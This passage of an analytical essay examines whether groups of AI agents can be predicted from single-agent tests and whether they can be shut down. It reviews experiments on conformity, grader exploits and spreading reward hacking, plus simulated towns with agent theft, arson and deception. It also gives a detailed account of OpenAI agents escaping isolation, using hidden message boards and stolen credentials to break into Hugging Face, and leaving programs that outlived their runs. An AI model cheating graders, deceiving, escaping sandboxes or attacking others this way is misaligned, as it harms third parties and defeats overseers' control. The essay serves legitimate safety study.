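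Financial markets suggest that a network can be switched off even when people depend on it. Exchanges have the means and the recognised authority to halt trading, and American stock exchanges stayed closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A closure costs more the longer it lasts, and a partial halt can do harm that a complete one would avoid.

### What the Bank of England fears from AI traders

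Most trading programs in 2010 followed rules written by people. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to financial stability, described two risks that could arise if firms let more advanced AI make trading decisions. Firms that rely on the same few models or the same data could hold similar investments and sell them together in a crisis, making it worse. The committee also said a model could learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending it to.

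These are warnings about possible behaviour, not reports of a crash that AI agents have caused. The worry about similar models does have a clear precedent. In 2010, firms' private circuit breakers tripped together although each firm had set its own. A regulator could look for such shared reactions by running several firms' agents together in a simulated market. The firms would have to hand over their agents, and the simulation would have to include the links between markets that failed in 2010 and 2015.

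## Populations of language-model agents in experiments and on an open forum

A simulated market for trading agents would be worth building only if tests of each agent alone missed something. Experiments on groups of language-model agents offer some evidence of whether such tests do, because the experimenters often know how the same model behaves by itself. The agents in these experiments influence one another but can mostly work without one another's output, so the results are more relevant to Takahashi's claim about prediction than to his claim about shutdown.

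### A preference that first choices did not reveal

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how agents come to share a convention. In their game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random and asks each to name a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its own last five rounds, including its partners' choices, but its instructions do not mention the larger group. The standard group had 24 agents and the largest had 200. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

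Each group ended up using a single letter, even though nothing in the game rewards agreement across the whole group. An older mathematical model of the naming game predicts this agreement. However, some letters won much more often than others, while the model predicts that every letter is equally likely to win.

Sometimes the preferences of individual agents explained which letter won. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start, and the group settled on it. But when the only letters were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet groups of these agents still settled on M more often than on Q.

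The preference for M emerges by an agent's third choice. An agent might fail twice by choosing M when its partner chooses Q, then switching to Q when its next partner chooses M. It then chooses M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout that history, it chooses Q only 45 per cent of the time. The two figures would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike. Averaged over the most likely histories, the share choosing M is 56 per cent by the third choice. M's lead then grows because agents almost always stay with a letter that has just matched their partner's.

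A test of the agent's first choice would therefore have missed the group's preference. A better single-agent test could have found it, because each of those percentages describes how one agent responds to a given history. With two letters, each round has four possible outcomes, so five remembered rounds allow 1,024 histories. An evaluator could test one agent on all of them and calculate what a group would do. With ten letters there are ten billion histories, so running the group is easier.

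Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They began with groups in which every agent remembered only successful rounds with one letter, then added committed agents, which always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. It took more committed agents to overturn the letter that groups favoured than the other one, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of 25 per cent. Evaluators can measure the threshold for a particular model and convention, but they have little reason to expect the same figure for the next model.

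The game is unlike any real job. Nothing depends on which letter wins, partners meet at random, and the model is instructed to predict a player's next choice instead of making its own. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have learned about such experiments from their training text. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's group accepted that this is a general problem but denied that it explains their results. The objection matters less for prediction, because even if a model had read about naming games, its first choices would still have given no indication of which letter its groups would favour.

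*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, found that interaction can strengthen individual agents' preferences, override them or create new ones. The effect of group size was non-linear and differed between models, so a test with 24 agents may not predict what 2,000 will do.

### One number that predicts agreement

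In another experiment, a single measurement of how agents respond to a majority was enough to predict whether a group would agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two opinions with meaningless names. Every group started evenly divided, and agents took turns in random order. On its turn, an agent saw a list of all the others and the opinion each supported, then replied with the opinion it chose. It had no memory of earlier turns.

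For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

where

- m is the lead of the first opinion, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group;
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1;
- β is the "majority force". An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always joins the majority.

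In a group of 50 agents with β = 2, 30 support the first opinion. The lead m is 0.2, so the next agent picks that opinion with a probability of 69 per cent, although only 60 per cent of the group support it. Once 45 agents support it, the probability is 96 per cent.

Even if everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8 per cent for β = 2. A group of 50 will then have about 0.9 dissenters at a time on average, so it soon reaches complete agreement. A group of 1,000 will have about 18 and will practically never reach it. The average is about one dissenter when β = ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents, which gives about 55 agents for β = 2. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations in opinion.

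The measured β of each model gives an estimate of the largest group that can agree within a reasonable time.

| Model | Largest group expected to agree | Value of β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | 3.5 or more |

The simulations broadly fit these estimates. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed in all 20 runs, while Llama 3 agents moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed. For Llama 3 and GPT-4o, the time to agreement rose steeply as groups approached the sizes in the table. An evaluator could measure β without running a group, because these agents react only to a list of names and opinions, which the evaluator can make up.

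The formula predicts whether a group will agree but not which opinion will win. De Marzo and colleagues avoided that question by randomly swapping the two labels, which cancels an agent's slight preference for one of them. When the labels were "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was too strong to cancel and the formula failed. Their definition of agreement is also strict. It counts a group of 1,000 agents with β = 2 as having failed to agree, even though the same equation implies that about 98 per cent of them will share one opinion, which would be enough to cause a run on a bank.

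For most models β fell as the group grew, so an evaluator has to measure it with a list as long as the real group. That pattern may not hold for newer models. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo and other colleagues tested three of them in groups of 20 to 500 and found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly. Each agent's estimated bias towards one opinion tended to shrink in larger groups.

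Ashery's agents looked neutral because they were tested before they had interacted with other agents. β and the slope in Huberman and Hogg's model of shared servers both describe how an agent reacts to what others have done. Tests that measure this reaction in a single agent can predict a good deal about a group, provided the evaluator knows what the agents will see of one another.

### A hundred mathematicians and a flawed grader

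Unlike agents that pick letters, the agents in a case study published by six Google DeepMind researchers on 3 September 2026 had a reason to misbehave. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, describes the study in detail in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in a formal language that a program can check. They could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give no credit for it.

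The agents properly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading program that made it accept worthless proofs of unsolved conjectures. These proofs appeared in the library as accepted work, and other agents copied the method. Within about 27 minutes, the grading program had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Nine agents used the exploit without regard for the rule, and another five used it after first refusing. Twenty-four refused and raised the alarm. The other 62 never noticed the exploit, and many were still working on proofs when the problems ran out. The Next Web's headline, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, gives the share of all 100 agents. Of the 38 that knew about the exploit and so had a decision to make, 14 used it, or 37 per cent.

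The rules of the contest encouraged copying. Each problem closed for good once the grader accepted a proof, so an honest agent could work for a long time and lose to one that cheated in minutes. Fake proofs also kept appearing in the library with no penalty, which made the warning look empty, and one agent wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff".

The agents that objected used the same channels. One, prover-beta, checked the library, told three others privately that the proofs were fake, filed complaints and said it would stop work until the organisers restored integrity. Another, prover-rho, posted a public warning and reported the flaw. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested repairs to the grader. None of this stopped the cheating, because no agent could remove a false proof or challenge the credit for it, and nobody read the complaints until the run ended.

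The researchers could have stopped these agents easily because they controlled the whole system and nothing outside depended on it. Pausing the library alone might have prevented most of the copying. To act in time, someone would have had to read the complaints within those 27 minutes.

The Indian Express quotes the paper's advice to give agents attractive channels that people can monitor. Agents deprived of channels may set up hidden ones, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did. The paper also recommends graduated penalties and letting agents help make the rules. Both would be easier in a research group than on an open network with many owners.

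A test of one agent would probably have missed the exploit because agents rarely found it. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a flaw in a run of this length. An evaluator who tests one agent will miss the flaw 99 times out of 100, but at least one of a hundred agents searching independently will find it in about 63 per cent of runs. If all the agents can read that discovery, the others can then use the exploit without finding it themselves. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but does not say how many there were or how much the 27 minutes and the 14 cheats varied between them.

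### The same agent with and without a colleague's cheat

DeepMind had no comparison group of agents working without the library. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) includes such a comparison for a similar kind of cheating. In 17 experiments, agents wrote code for problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to use any trick to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. They could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

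Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table combines results from several of them, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
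| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no mark, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

An evaluator who tested this model alone and found a cheating rate of 7 per cent would have badly underestimated the rate in a team. But in many of the experiments the agent did work alone. Vaid placed a file of earlier submissions in its folder, and the agent read the file and cheated. These single-agent tests revealed the danger because they included what other agents would have left behind.

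The warnings also help explain why the protest at DeepMind failed. They worked well against a cheat that nobody had approved but poorly against one that the system had accepted. DeepMind's grader accepted each fake proof before any agent could object, and the library then displayed the proof as good work.

The AI reviewer approved just one cheat in 172, but this was only a partial defence because about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. They may have done so partly because the record contained working code for a test that honest code could not pass. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from shared records but did not test this.

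Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In live teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. They did so because a sentence in the team's instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, not because they were in a team. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in only 4 of 68.

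Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated grew from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated was 12 per cent after three rounds. On a second programming problem, however, no agent in the networks cheated, so a forecast based on the spread in the first problem would have been poor.

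The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and other language models helped to judge which submissions were cheats. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The study is still the best evidence so far that what agents see of one another can change their behaviour, because its designs were preregistered and its samples were large.

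### Five simulated towns

Agents in a company's software may work side by side for weeks, much longer than in any of these experiments. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools to talk, trade credits, propose laws and vote on them. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software let agents steal, burn buildings and punch each other.

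All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of them, all ten agents ran on the same model, a different one in each town. The agents in the fifth town ran on a mixture of those four models.

| Model | Agents alive in its own town after 15 days | Share of actions that were violent, theft or arson, own town | Same share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
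| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Claude agents passed one law after another, with 98 per cent of votes in favour. The Grok agents all died within four days, after a wave of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but cast no votes and failed to keep themselves alive. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

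Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it, and that a model that passes a safety test alone may behave unsafely among others. Part of their evidence is that Claude agents committed no crimes when they were only among other Claude agents, but committed three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. One agent committed all three, so this is very little evidence for a claim about contagion.

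The claim also depends on which rules count, because Claude agents behaved better in mixed company when measured by confirmed deception. The Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18 that could be verified from the town's accounts. Typically, an agent said it had no credits left and begged for more while still holding some. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent.

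The drop in crime among Grok agents, from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent, is a much larger change. It suggests that calmer neighbours can restrain an agent, but only three Grok agents lived in the mixed town, and agents on the same model differed widely there. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, while the third committed three. Given this variation, three Grok agents are too few to show reliably how the change of neighbours affected them.

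The study compared different kinds of group and had no agent living alone, so it cannot directly show what a single-agent test would have missed. It does offer some hope of prediction, because the towns had clearly diverged within the first week. Akkil and colleagues think an operator could forecast the long-run outcome from the first days, but they did not try to forecast a new run. The mixed town would have been hard to forecast. Crimes there rose quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the agents had developed restraint or because so many had died.

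They ran each town several times, without saying how many, and report that the general outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied. The published figures come from one "representative" run per town. The models were cheaper versions, not the best that each company offered.

The authors work for Emergence AI, which builds both the simulation and software for coordinating agents. The company stands to gain if customers decide that testing single models is not enough. It has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts, but an independent replication with many runs would be more convincing.

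### A forum with little conversation

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has far more members than any of these experiments. It reported over 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million. Sign-ups are a poor measure of activity. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found 6,159 agents in data from the first three and a half days. They wrote 115,031 comments, of which 93.5 per cent received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of popular templates.

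It is unclear how much of this people wrote or directed. *Let There Be Claws* notes that the site had weak or no checks on whether an account was run by an agent or a person. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of human influence on the forum, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats every participant as an agent, which seems too confident.

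Meta bought the forum in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites, so one company could presumably close it. The agents would keep running wherever their owners had installed them, and most would lose nothing they needed, because an agent whose comments go unanswered can run just as well without the others. The agents therefore coexist in large numbers but do not yet depend on one another. They would if they began to hire one another through the forum for work their owners relied on, and closing it would then do real harm.

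## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by sharing tools, findings and stolen login credentials. They relied on one another, whereas most agents on Moltbook would have lost little if the others had vanished. OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack anyone or meant them to communicate.

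The fullest account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI asked them to look only at a limited period (Fortune, 2026) and could remove non-public information from their report. The main source for events before and after the attack is OpenAI's own technical report.

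### A shared project and a shared mistake

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret code called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95 per cent of those that later joined the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

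ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some got past their isolation and set up a message board on 8 July. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

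The agents worked out within a few hours how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get round this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer did not perform. One agent working alone could have made the same mistake, but these agents also passed it on to newcomers through the board as an established fact.

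### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, the amount of work an agent can do before its run ends. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and it became the board's main coordinator. It issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

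An automatic count of the agents' messages for 7–13 July found 37,386 that shared information or ideas, 19,261 that asked questions or made requests, and only 3,810 that coordinated work. The agents also posted more than 5,000 files, many containing tools that other agents could run.

The agents developed rules for sharing resources, such as "HOLD" to make others wait and "VETO" to block a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and the agent responsible for the file did not reply. Another agent announced a countdown, received no objection and put back a copy, and the first agent later thanked it. The rules worked less well when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan and went ahead when none came. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

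Sharing also let the agents learn from experiments that ended an agent's run. The scorer started only after an agent had finished, so no agent could observe its own scoring. Some agents near the end of their budgets therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board once scoring began. One such program, which several other agents helped to prepare, revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. Another agent tried to restart its own environment and never returned, and the others warned against trying it again.

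### Why they attacked Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning it found a way to read private data from the company's servers, and another agent posted a demonstration. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The agents eventually gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

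An early report in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find clues in records of earlier ExploitGym runs. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
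|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for around 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for roughly 30 it was to find solutions or records. A person would need over 1,000 hours to read the board's messages at a minute each, even without the files, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The model made errors and had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out.

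A more basic objection is that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport cites research showing this. It is a good reason to distrust single quotations, especially dramatic ones. But the agents put great effort into projects that made sense only if the scorer was the obstacle. That effort is evidence for the investigators' conclusion that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote.

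Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped for either reason. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it.

The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Twenty-four of DeepMind's hundred agents had raised the alarm, but they had a channel for complaints. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no way to report what they saw, though they did not look for one.

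### What tests of one agent could have shown

Individual agents had already shown much of this behaviour during training in May. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task it could not complete tried to break through OpenAI's network restrictions. On 12 May, another left a note asking other agents to upload a missing file if they had it. The next day, a third used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to search for the same file. An evaluator who looked closely at these runs could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would break rules, use other people's credentials and ask one another for help.

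Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from this earlier board to help them reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both the board and the forbidden access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Learning from runs that had ended and working on many approaches at once did require a group. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the board's milestones. This remains a judgement, because they had no comparison with a lone agent on the same total budget. A few agents made the decisive discoveries in the attack. One found both the credentials and the first way in, and another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. A single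 agent might have managed both steps, but it could hardly have spread through the company's systems so quickly. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised program to administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

Vaid's experiments showed that an agent working alone may cheat once it can read what others have left behind. OpenAI could therefore have run a better single-agent test by giving one agent a copy of the May or June messages and counting how often it joined in. From the results, OpenAI might well have predicted that nearly every agent would take part, but it could not have predicted what a new board would contain, and therefore which company the agents would attack.

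### The dispute over the word "swarm"

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that "swarm" became the usual name for the agents after the incident. The agents sometimes used the word for themselves. It suggests collective intelligence, but also stupid or destructive behaviour. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI-safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm of agents to a bee colony, which he says might be better viewed as "one single mind". Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

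In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) use the word "swarm" without assuming that the agents share a mind. They define an unruly swarm as a population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even when each agent has been aligned separately, or made to follow human values. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back without a catch, while ten carry on and bring one home, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could likewise lose out to agents that ignore the rules.

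This mechanism explains little of what happened at OpenAI. The agents were not competing for a limited resource, and they shared most discoveries freely, whereas DeepMind's agents could lose a problem for good if another agent solved it first. Single agents at OpenAI had also tried to get round restrictions in May, so the misbehaviour did not begin with competition. Bariach and Law's wider point fits the incident better, because what each agent did depended heavily on what others had posted.

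Newport gave a less dramatic explanation before their essay appeared. He first described the swarm as an ordinary technique in which a program splits its task among helper programs. He corrected this on 1 September, after learning from METR's report that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate agents. He added that the model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate, which made the messages between agents less surprising. OpenAI confirms that it trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents.

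The agents' similarity therefore explains much of their behaviour. Nearly all were copies of one model with similar tasks, and they read the same notes, so they often chose the same next step. They also made some of the same inventions independently. For example, two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the second apparently hadn't copied the first. The table of motives lists a reason connected with its own score for almost every agent, but lists helping others for only about a fifth and following an assignment or a division of labour for a quarter.

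Self-sacrifice seems harder to explain this way. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* finds a "kamikaze logic" in the agents that risked their own runs to inform others, although it warns against attributing loyalty or fear of death to them. But many of these agents believed they had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or thought the scorer would fail them anyway for having already seen the flag. Training to cooperate may explain why they gave up even the little they had left.

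The agents did not always work together, either. Some overwrote others' work. One tried to postpone a risky experiment it had promised to run, but gave in when others pressed it to keep its promise. The main coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing it could use.

A commenter on the forum post *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* goes further and says that the attack was caused only by what each agent wanted, not by any group dynamic. That overlooks how the agents influenced one another. Each may have wanted a passing score from the start, but hundreds turned to Hugging Face only after one had shown it could be done.

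### How OpenAI stopped them

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents using a message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised software server offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
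| 19 July | An alert about its own systems prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and stops the ExploitGym tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports all work with the research model's family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model and its derivatives |

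OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time. It owned them and ran them on its own systems, and nobody disputed its right to end a test. The staff on call in June had traced the suspicious activity to the right test. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp in early July that the board existed or what it meant. This delay was closer to what Sourbut calls imperceptibility, since the people who could have acted did not recognise the danger in time. None of the three obstacles to a shutdown explains it.

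During the attack, Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access but could not stop them. OpenAI had the ability to stop them but did not know that they were attacking anyone. It discovered its agents' connection to the attack almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

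The attack continued after many of its agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. These included its most important coordinators, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, but that evening an agent obtained another private file, and on 13 July others got into Hugging Face's source code.

The agents' notes and tools also outlasted them. OpenAI had replaced the server holding an earlier board on 6 July, but agents created new boards two days later. Their model had been trained while such a board existed, so wiping the messages did not stop agents from creating boards. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software server. When OpenAI contained the incident the next day, it therefore stopped the tests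 and also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

The shutdown still took more than a week to complete. On 29 July, OpenAI found and stopped another, little-used version of the research model. It now decides whether to restart these models based on the particular task, and applies restrictions and monitoring. The company reports no effect on its products or their availability. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use, and the investigators relied on it in August.

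### A network that was cheap to stop

The agents were closer to being interdependent than those on Moltbook, because many of their projects required other agents' findings. But each could have passed its test alone by submitting the flag it already knew how to calculate, so they depended on one another largely because they were mistaken about the scorer.

Shutting the agents down was also unusually easy to justify. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, so stopping it delayed research but interrupted no public service. The agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, but they ran at OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop them all without anyone else's permission. The incident therefore offers little evidence about Takahashi's claim that dependence would make a network impossible to shut down. The decision would have been harder if OpenAI had needed to withdraw GPT-5.6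 Sol, which its customers were using.

The incident bears more directly on his claim about prediction. An attack of some kind was foreseeable by the end of June, because agents had already broken into OpenAI's own software server and were exchanging messages about it. The choice of Hugging Face was much harder to foresee, because it depended on which credentials an agent happened to find and post. The investigation did not establish that the agents' behaviour was chaotic in the mathematical sense. Testing this would require several runs from nearly identical starting conditions, and OpenAI has good reason not to repeat the incident outside a far more secure environment.

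## Withdrawing an AI model in use: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, had to withdraw a newly released model. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and cut off every user three days later. Customers had already begun to work with the model, so the case offers some evidence about the disruption that stopping a model causes, an obstacle that hardly arose at OpenAI.

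### How access ended

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that it had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which reconstructs the day from unnamed sources on both sides.

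| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
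| 26 June | The government allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again |

The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, wherever that person was (quoted in News Times, 2026, reposting a Bloomberg report). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The rule took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, although the order did not tell it to shut anything down.

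The stop was much broader than the order required because Anthropic could not disconnect foreigners without also disconnecting Americans. Italy's grid operator, by contrast, could disconnect reservoir pumps before homes. Two weeks later the government restored access selectively by naming the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were over 100, all of them US companies or federal agencies.

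Other companies also offered Fable 5 to their customers. GitHub, which hosts software projects, suspended it in its coding assistant the same day. Amazon's cloud business confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5*. The model ran in many places, but Anthropic could have it stopped in all of them. It could not have done so if users had been able to download the model and run it themselves.

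Fable 5 went offline less than five hours after the written order arrived and stayed offline for a little over 18 days. Anthropic was still arguing with officials after it learned that the order was coming, so the technical work may have taken much less than five hours. But even a shutdown that took the 90 minutes the government first allowed would have been too slow to stop the Italian blackout or the cheating at DeepMind, each of which was over in under half an hour.

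### A disputed order that worked

Anthropic initially refused officials' request to withdraw the model, but later complied with their order to do so while objecting publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

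The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls normally apply to goods, software or technical knowledge leaving the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad sends a model a question and receives an answer. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional hearing that other government departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

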